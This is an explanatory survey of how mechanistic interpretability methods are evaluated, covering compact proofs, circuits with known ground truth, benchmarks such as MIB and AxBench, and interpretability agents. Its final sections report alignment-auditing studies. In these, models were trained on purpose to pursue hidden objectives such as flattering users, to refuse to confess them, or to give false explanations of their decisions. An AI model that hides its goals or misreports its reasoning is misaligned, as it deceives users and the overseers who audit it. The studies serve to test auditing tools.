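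The scheme doesn't stop a researcher from choosing the candidates and questions to suit a favourite explanation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* admits. In the example, a researcher who dislikes B can leave both circuits containing it off the list. If she then asks only about ordinary behaviour, A is the only candidate with no errors. She would have to report her short list, so a careful reader could treat it as an assumption. Dropping difficult questions is less effective, because when some candidate answers every question perfectly, asking fewer questions can only add to the candidates tied for first place.

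Disclosure helps only if readers can recognise a bad choice. The questions to add are obvious in a network with two parts, but in a large one, different pathways may operate in different contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. The simpler checks need little computation because they can use stored activations, but the paper warns that a broad set of questions about interventions may require a prohibitive amount of data.

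### Explanations that shorten a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about compact proofs, which test an explanation by whether it helps someone prove that the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP block. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the team could measure a network's exact accuracy by trying them all.

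Their explanation was that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. To turn this into a proof, they wrote programs that use the explanation as a shortcut to calculate an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the programs assume the worst possible value wherever the explanation leaves something out.

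| Method | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking the pathways separately needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, and their guarantees are weaker because the explanation doesn't match the network exactly. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found that guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

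Assuming the worst prevents researchers from choosing a favourable ablation and penalises an explanation that misses a pathway. The XOR network in the previous section adds two halves, each worth 0 or 0.5, and answers 1 if the total is above 0.25. Someone who knows only the first half can prove that the network is right when the answer is 1, because the other half can't lower the total. But when the answer is 0, the unexplained half might add 0.5 and cause an error. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore 50%, although the first half gets every answer right on its own.

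The same worst-case reasoning limits the method to small networks. If 100 unexplained errors of size 1 point in random directions, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that they don't all line up. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified three of the matrices that determine where the head attends. Each simplification was nearly accurate, but the worst-case bound on their combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Errors have more chances to build up in networks with more layers, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why small errors don't.

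The size of the vocabulary is another obstacle. Testing every 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take about $10^{94}$ runs. Even the proof that guaranteed 95.3% takes time proportional to the cube of the vocabulary size, so it would take nearly 500 million times as long for 50,000 tokens as for 64, assuming the model still has only one layer. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but very hard to give for answering a question helpfully.

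Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior, which would make larger networks easier to handle but give up the certainty of a proof. Researchers were still working on compact proofs in 2025, when Ayonrinde and Jaburi cited a new paper led by Jaburi.

Even where proofs are possible, they don't always show which explanation is better. One explanation may give a shorter proof and another a tighter guarantee, and nobody has established how to weigh length against tightness.

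### A dispute about multiplication

Compact proofs have helped with one disagreement, over how small networks learn to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. Lan and colleagues use this disagreement to argue for shared auditing. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the same set. One element leaves the others unchanged when combined with them, each element has an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of a longer combination doesn't affect the result. The whole numbers, including negative ones, form a group under addition.

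The main example is the group of all 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network with a single hidden layer receives two shuffles and has to output the one shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other, for any of the $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ pairs.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that such networks represent shuffles as matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In this account, the network converts both inputs into matrices, multiplies them and looks for the shuffle whose matrix matches the product.

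In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied the same task and type of network but argued instead that the network sorts shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related shuffles. For instance, the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place form a coset. Roughly, each neuron uses the cosets of the two inputs to narrow down which coset contains the answer, and enough neurons together identify a single shuffle.

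In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a structure that both groups had missed. (Wilson Wu, the lead author, is not the Wu who defended distributed alignment search.) In the card example, the network learns five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. The matrix of a shuffle rearranges these arrows just as the shuffle rearranges the cards, so the network uses the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. Sorting the 120 shuffles by where their matrices send one particular arrow also gives five families of 24, which are cosets.

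The arrows also show why the network gets the right answer. For inputs $x$ and $y$ and a possible answer $z$, let $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $x$. If $z$ is correct, $g$ leaves every card where it is. A typical part of the network gives $z$ the score

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} w(b,b')\; b \cdot \rho(g)b', \qquad w(b,b') = \max\big(0,\ a \cdot (b - b')\big),$$

where $b$ and $b'$ run over the five arrows, $\rho(g)$ is the matrix of $g$, and $a$ is a fixed direction that the network has learned. If the arrows have length one, the product $b \cdot \rho(g)b'$ is 1 when the matrix moves $b'$ onto $b$ and $-1/4$ otherwise.

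For the correct answer, no arrows move, so only pairs with $b = b'$ could give a product of 1, and those pairs have zero weight. Every other pair gives $-1/4$, and the minus sign in front of the sum makes the total score $W/4$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights. For a wrong answer, at least two arrows move. Unless $a$ lies in a special direction, some pair with a positive weight then gives 1, which lowers the score by $5/4$ of that weight, so the correct answer scores higher.

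Wu and colleagues turned the explanation into a compact proof to check whether trained networks work this way. A program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the others. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The calculation took a third of the time needed to try every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the team had trained on the card group. Using only the explanations from the earlier papers, the team couldn't find a proof that was faster than trying every input and still gave a useful guarantee.

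The earlier studies couldn't settle the dispute between them because both had found something real. Evidence that the network contains the matrices doesn't count against the coset account, or vice versa. Neither account was complete enough to show that the correct answer must get the highest score.

The other proposals would probably have been less decisive. The tests by Shi and colleagues check which connections matter, but this disagreement was mainly about what the same neurons compute. Causal scrubbing would have tested the two accounts unequally. To test the claim that a part of the network depends only on an input's coset, an experimenter can swap that part's activations among the 24 shuffles in the coset and see whether performance drops. But the matrices that matter here are different for all 120 shuffles, so a claim only that a part represents the matrix allows no swaps there and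 can't fail the test. A commenter on Redwood Research's post reported using causal scrubbing to check earlier work on both modular arithmetic and groups. The commenter said the modular arithmetic explanations held up well but gave no result for groups.

The scheme in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would have required each group to state its questions and include the other's account among the candidates. That might have shown much sooner that the accounts were compatible, but each group could still have chosen questions that favored its own account. A guarantee of accuracy provides a single scale for comparing all the accounts, and their authors cannot adjust it.

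The comparison still depends on how hard someone looks for a proof. Wu and colleagues constructed the proofs for both their own explanation and the earlier ones, and their failure to find a good proof from an earlier explanation doesn't show that none exists. Their own explanation's guarantee also fell below 95% for the remaining 55% of the networks. This could mean that those networks work differently, or only that the proof allowed for errors that never occur.

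## Can networks with known workings supply a standard?

Wu and colleagues could rank rival accounts of the card network because a proof gave each one a number, but useful proofs exist only for very small networks. Other researchers use networks whose workings they already know, so they can run an interpretability method on one and count the method's mistakes.

Nobody has ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the network works, for an ordinary trained network. Researchers who write a program for finding circuits often try it on GPT-2 small and compare its output with the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Without ground truth, they can't tell which result is wrong when the two disagree, or whether both missed the same heads when they agree.

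### Compiling a program into a network

The most direct way to know how a network works is to write the program it runs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents software that converts a short program into the parameters of a transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects some tokens and averages over them becomes an attention head.

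One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. At each position, select that token and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks of the selected tokens.

For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr puts the first step in an MLP block and the other two in an attention head. The residual stream is 14 numbers wide, with twelve for the input, one for the marks and one for the fraction. A method that locates the marks in the wrong place, or leaves that attention head out of the circuit, is clearly wrong. Other researchers soon used such networks to test a program that searches for circuits automatically. Networks built from programs were also the only ones to pass all three strict tests by Shi and colleagues.

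These networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their parameters are zero, and every variable has a place in the residual stream to itself. RASP also can't express a computation that makes one word somewhat more likely than another, which is most of what a language model does.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer numbers, keeping every other parameter fixed. The "x" network worked as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A network that sorts a list also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer worked as its program specified. The original network recorded each token's new position by switching on one of several numbers, while the compressed one seemed to use the size of a single number. This happened even though the training penalised any departure from the original at every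 layer. Once training has changed a network, its program is no longer a reliable standard for judging explanations of it.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted trained networks with known circuits. They start with a circuit and an ordinary transformer, and assign each part of the circuit to a part of the transformer. During training they repeatedly replace the value of one part of the circuit, and of the matching part of the transformer, with its value on another input. They penalise the transformer if its output then differs from the circuit's.

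An earlier version of this procedure stopped there, which left a loophole. Suppose the network should compute $3x + 2$ in one assigned part. Two other parts could add $x$ and subtract it again. The output would be right, and every swap in the assigned part would have the expected effect, but the two extra parts would still be doing something that the circuit doesn't mention. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap values in the unassigned parts and penalise any change in the output. The full penalty is

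$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{assigned}} + \lambda L_{\text{unassigned}},$$

where the first term covers wrong answers on normal inputs, the other two cover failed swaps, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Training continues until all the swaps on a separate set of inputs come out as they should.

Of the collection's 86 networks, 85 have circuits that come from compiled programs. The other is a transformer with six layers, four heads per layer, and a simplified indirect-object circuit. Training a network usually took between one and eight hours on a single workstation processor, so almost any university group could do it.

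Gupta and colleagues used new networks with known circuits to settle a comparison that had been unclear. In earlier tests, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, ACDC, a program that tests connections by intervening on them, had done about as well as subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. On 16 of the new networks, ACDC was clearly better. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance ($p \approx 0.0004$).

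### Planting a fault

Researchers can also train a network so that they know one fact about how it works, even if the rest remains unknown. Lindner and colleagues mention several studies that did this with image classifiers. Some matched the background of each training photograph to its label so that the classifier would learn to rely on the background, and another reassigned the labels for a similar purpose. A heat map that highlights only the object is then wrong. In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed a related test, in which researchers plant a fault in a network and see which methods can find it.

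Researchers can plant a fault in a full-sized classifier, so the network doesn't have to be simple. But they know the correct explanation for only one part of its behaviour. They also have to confirm that the classifier learned the planted cue, for instance by changing an image's background and checking that the prediction changes.

### Are built networks too tidy?

Lindner and colleagues accept that a method may do well on a built network because the network is unusually easy to interpret. The method could rely on each variable having a separate place in a compiled network, and be no use elsewhere. They recommend treating such tests as a minimum requirement. They also note that a good method might fail the tests because it depends on a feature of real models that compiled networks lack.

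Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their networks are closer to ordinary ones than Tracr's compiled networks are. In one example, the parameters of an MLP block had almost the same spread of values as in a network trained normally on the same task, while the spread in the compiled network was quite different. They also ran ACDC on the new, compiled and normally trained networks for 11 tasks, ablated the parts it left out and measured the remaining accuracy. The results for the normally trained networks resembled those for the new networks more than those for the compiled ones. This is an improvement on Tracr, but two networks can have similar parameters and respond similarly to one method while working differently. Each of these networks also does only one task, whereas a language model does a great many with the same parts. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders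 because their networks have too few features.

The networks still show some effects of how they were built. Their gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes inside the network, were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. Subnetwork probing and some other methods rely on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues think the small gradients may explain these methods' poor results. If so, ACDC's clear win is partly due to how the networks were trained.

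The circuits in these networks are also known only in a limited sense. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only parts inside the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, parts outside it did too. They say this could mean the circuits are not entirely correct, or just that zeros are an unreliable replacement, as many researchers believe. The training used swapped values, so it guarantees the circuit only for that kind of intervention.

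Gupta and colleagues defend the collection as a worst-case test, arguing that a method which can't find the right circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. This claim is stronger than the minimum bar, and a later benchmark casts doubt on it.

### A benchmark on ordinary models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods mainly on four existing language models rather than on networks built for testing. The four are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the indirect-object sentences, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues chose the last two because interpretability researchers had hardly studied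 them.

One track of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. No answer key exists for these models, so the score depends on behaviour. It starts from the normalised score $f$ described earlier, which is 1 if a circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated one. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes. If $C_k$ is its circuit with a share $k$ of the model's connections, the two measures are

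$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, increases with any difference from the model, so lower is better. If $f$ were 1 at every size, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If $f$ were 1.5 at every size, because the circuits left out parts that hurt the model's performance, CPR would rise to 1.5 and CMD would worsen to 0.5. Mueller and colleagues created two measures because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" to mean both doing the task well and matching the model.

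In practice they measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. This explains why random circuits score about 0.75. A random circuit does almost nothing at 50% of the connections or below, which adds 0.5 to its CMD, and the straight line from there up to the full model adds another 0.25. Small circuits hardly affect the score, half of which comes from circuits with more than half the model's connections. A method could get a CMD below 0.02 even if its circuits with 1% of the connections or fewer, the ones a person might hope to understand, were all useless.

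Exact activation patching tests each connection separately, which takes one run of the model per connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together in a few runs. If a connection carries the activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on another, the estimated effect on the output measure $m$ is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

This assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation, which is often untrue. Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts; Mueller and colleagues used five.

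They also ran the methods on one network of the InterpBench type, trained to follow a known circuit for the indirect-object task. The score for this network is the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The table shows some of the results for this task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
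|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs, values from altered prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching did worse than random choice on the known circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2 small. Researchers who followed the worst-case argument would have discarded it. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar activations without intervening, matched integrated gradients on the known circuit but fell far behind them on the trained models.

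The comparison is confounded, however. It involves only one built network, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored worse because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. One column also checks connections against an answer key, while the others check behaviour. CMD uses values from altered prompts, which favours methods that search with the same kind of values. The methods might therefore have ranked differently across the columns even if the built network were perfectly realistic. Calculating CMD on the built network as well could separate these explanations.

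Attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average across all the models and tasks. This helps groups with little computing power, because exact patching becomes impractical on the larger models. Methods that choose whole attention heads instead of connections did poorly, partly because including a head adds all its outgoing connections, which uses up the number of connections allowed.

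### What happened when other teams entered

BlackboxNLP, a workshop for language researchers, held an open competition on the benchmark in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

One team averaged the scores from several existing methods, which raised CPR for the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs. Another team found that a connection's estimated effect could be positive on some samples of the training data and negative on others, so it resampled the data many times and dropped the connections whose effect kept changing sign. Its circuits were among the closest to the full models on most tasks. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the ranking depends on the measure.

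A set of circuits can score well on CPR and badly on CMD. For any one set, CMD is at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1. The averaging method scored 2.43 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for the same task and model. Circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the two scores must come from different circuits. A circuit that favours the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does may be useful for finding the parts that help, but it describes the model poorly.

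Methods that worked on one trained model also sometimes failed on another. A method that traces whole paths from input to output got a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, level with the best, but 0.57 on Qwen, not much better than random. The method that drops unstable connections did well in almost every case, but it scored 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, worse than the older methods' scores of around 0.1. None of these models was built to be interpretable, so tidiness can't explain these failures.

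### Finding a variable

The benchmark's other track tests claims about where a model stores a particular quantity. For addition, the quantity is whether to carry a one. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry, while adding 30 + 47 does not. If an experimenter runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the activations thought to hold the carry with those from a run on 30 + 47, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

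Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Arad and colleagues give figures for one variable in Gemma, the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, swaps worked 77% of the time with DAS, 63% with selected neurons and 51% with selected autoencoder features.

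DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions to make these swaps succeed. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, because the same procedure selected both. It also complements benchmarks such as SAEBench (2025), which mainly compare sparse autoencoders with one another. Training autoencoders to reconstruct activations gave no advantage over neurons here in locating what the model uses. The result covers only the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries and a few variables, so a better dictionary might still do well.

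Even in the best layer, the original methods scored only 44% on Gemma and 65% on Llama for the carry. Mueller and colleagues present the carrying algorithm only as a hypothesis, and a 2025 paper by Nikankin and others argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Without ground truth, the low scores can't show whether the methods failed to find the carry or the models don't use one.

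One team entered this track of the competition, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. On Llama, these raised the score for the country a city belongs to from 58% to 70%. Only one was tried on the carry variable, and it made no difference. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues had shown, and call for more controls. An obvious control would be to run the same methods on untrained copies of the models.

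### Published explanations as the answer key

The benchmark scores which parts of a network a method identifies, but not how it describes them. Researchers sometimes evaluate descriptions by treating published explanations as correct and comparing against them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) tests this approach on an automated system built around Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025.

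The system receives 20 example prompts and a list of the parts in a circuit. For each part, Claude proposes several hypotheses, runs experiments such as activation patching, revises its hypotheses and writes a description. It then groups the parts that seem to do the same job. Another language model, GPT-5, tries to match each description to one from the published analysis of that circuit. The six published analyses include two of the indirect-object task in different models. Over three rounds, the system made 6,382 requests to its tools, about 14 for each part it analysed.

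Its descriptions agreed with the published ones fairly often, though seldom completely. But a much simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for an answer in a single response, did about as well. Either the extra experiments added little, or the score doesn't measure what they added.

Some of the disagreements probably came from errors in the answer key. One paper had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 passages of general text, that head gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. A careful system that declined to use the label would lose a point.

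Agreement can also mislead. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number along with their roles. It never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, and it mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that Claude was already able to describe the circuit. For another task, tracking what is in which box, Claude guessed roughly the right algorithm without running anything. Some answer keys are also short. The greater-than circuit has only two groups of parts, so a judge matching descriptions at random would be right half the time.

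The researchers tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on the indirect-object task fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so Claude was using the evidence to some extent. Below that level accuracy barely changed, which could mean that Claude recognised the pattern despite the noise or remembered the answer.

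They also tried a score that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should hardly change the model's output, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between heads. Let $a$ be a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score for that head is

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

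which is positive if the head is closer to its own group. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the published groups averaged 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the automated system's groups 0.03. In another task, about coloured objects, the published groups scored only 0.02. Good groups can still have bad descriptions, though, and this score wouldn't reveal them.

A network with a known circuit would solve several of these problems. If a researcher trained a new one for the test, no language model's training data could include a description of it, and nobody would have to trust an earlier paper's labels. The doubts about tidy networks would then apply to the test, but if an automated system misdescribed a six-layer network, ambiguity in published work could not explain the error.

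### What a leaderboard would give academics

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives reviewers a result they can compare across papers for two kinds of method, which most interpretability papers don't provide. It fixes the tasks, the altered prompts and the measures, so researchers can't pick whichever ones suit their method. Entrants upload their circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on private test examples. For the indirect-object task, these contain names that don't appear in the public data. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at two bytes each, so a student with one good processor can take part. University researchers did most of the work on the benchmark.

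Even so, only four teams entered the competition across both tracks, and none of the circuit methods covered all 11 combinations of model and task. The averaging method covered three. Arad and colleagues list memory limits, running time and a shortage of processors before a deadline among the possible reasons. They didn't compare the methods' running times, so a reviewer can't tell whether a slightly better score took a hundred times as long to produce. If reviewers demanded results for all 11 combinations, groups with more computing power would again have an advantage, though a much smaller one than if reviewers demanded results on a 405-billion-parameter model.

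A leaderboard also changes what people work on. The best CMD for the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small was already 0.02 before the competition, and the best entries matched it. Anyone who wants a visible improvement on that task now has to pursue CPR, which has no upper limit and rewards circuits for outperforming the model. Entrants can still tune their methods to a measure that gives small circuits almost no weight, even though hidden test sentences prevent them from memorising examples. Mueller and colleagues included unfamiliar tasks partly because they worried that researchers would keep improving on the same narrow ones.

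Organisers could build networks with new circuits for every round, since each takes only a few hours to train, and reveal the answers afterwards. If a method did well on both the new circuits and the ordinary models, its success would be hard to dismiss as a product of tuning. The result would still show only how well the method finds the right parts, and a reviewer would need another way to judge the explanation of what those parts do.

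## Should an explanation be judged by what people can do with it?

Even without a known correct explanation to compare it with, a reviewer can judge a description of a network's parts by what people can do with it. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to pictures of dogs, and someone concludes that it detects dogs. An engineer would want to be able to use that claim to control the network, for example by removing the neuron to stop the network from recognising dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, while leaving everything else intact. The engineer might also accept an explanation that predicts the network's failures on new inputs, or one complete enough for someone to replace the network with a simpler program.

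Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that weak evaluation slows progress towards practical tools. Orgad and colleagues cite his argument and give their own, more formal version of the engineering standard. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model guide a decision that has a purpose outside interpretability and that nobody would have made without them.

They rate research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action: "could inform safety research" is vague, while a full set of instructions is concrete. Validation is the strength of the evidence that the action works. The indirect-object circuit is low on both. Research that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human players is high on both. Orgad and colleagues also give researchers a checklist:

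1. Name a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Decide who would use the findings, such as developers, doctors or regulators.
3. Spell out what those people could do with them.
4. Carry out the action and measure its effects.
5. Test it in realistic settings, including large models and real data.
6. Check that it beats standard alternatives, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience explanations they can use.

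Comparison with standard alternatives is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". If adding a sentence to the prompt achieves the same result, the explanation gives the user no advantage.

### Steering a model without a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for steering, or changing a model's activations so that its answers take on a chosen property. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The data for each concept were 72 texts in which GPT-4o-mini had included the concept and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

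The first task was to detect whether a new text contained the concept. The second was to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated requests. Most of the interpretability methods do this by adding a direction $w$ to the activations,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The simplest choice of $w$ is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For a sparse autoencoder, $w$ is the direction of the feature whose label names the concept. The prompting method leaves the activations alone and adds an instruction, written by another language model, to include the concept.

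A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), for responding to the request ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that never mentions the bridge therefore gets nothing, and neither does one that repeats "bridge" until it stops making sense.

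| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The same, with the feature chosen using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
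| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin, and sparse autoencoders did worse than subtracting one average from another. Using the example texts to choose a better feature almost closed the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. The linear probe ranked near the top at detection but near the bottom at steering, so a direction can be used to detect a concept without giving much control over it. A program that counts words and uses no data from inside the network scored 0.914 at detection, so a high score on that task is weak evidence about a model's internals.

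Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison is therefore fair for someone who just wants answers about bridges, but it is a harsh test of whether a feature's label is right. Wu and colleagues also accept that poor labels partly explain the autoencoders' results. The labels came from an automatic system that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

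Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They matched features in the 9-billion-parameter model to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the site's forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

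The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts and the new ones may be easier. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answers included the concept, the gap between features and prompts had mostly closed. Both studies used dictionaries from the same Gemma Scope release, so much of the earlier failure may have been due to the labels.

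### Searching for a hidden objective

A researcher steering a model already knows what it should do, whereas an auditor has to find out what is wrong with it. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the objective.

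Researchers can rerun an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that replayed the exercise and found the objective in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic thought that interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to success. It had used this exercise to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models.

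AuditBench tests more models. Its main collection contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Each was then trained in one of two ways not to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

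Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which also worked only with text, used another language model to write many varied prompts and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations helped with the easiest models, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

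In one case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, but in 15 of 16 with a tool that supplied the opening words of the model's answers.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to separate what a tool reveals from what anyone could learn by asking the model. The researchers trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten decisions from each model, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

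| What the agent received | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Also a traced circuit | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped in all three groups. But when the model was truthful, asking the model worked at least as well. The autoencoder and circuit tools gave no reliable benefit.

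Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $A$ be the best possible accuracy for someone who has the example decisions $D$ and the model's explanation $V$, and let $A_W$ be the best possible accuracy when they also have the tool's output $W$. Then

$$0 \le A_W - A \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $Y$ is the model's decision on a new input $X$. The term $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about that decision beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already reveal. An evenly balanced yes-or-no decision contains about 0.69 units of information. A tool that supplies 0.02 of them can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and one that only repeats what the model has already said can't raise it at all.

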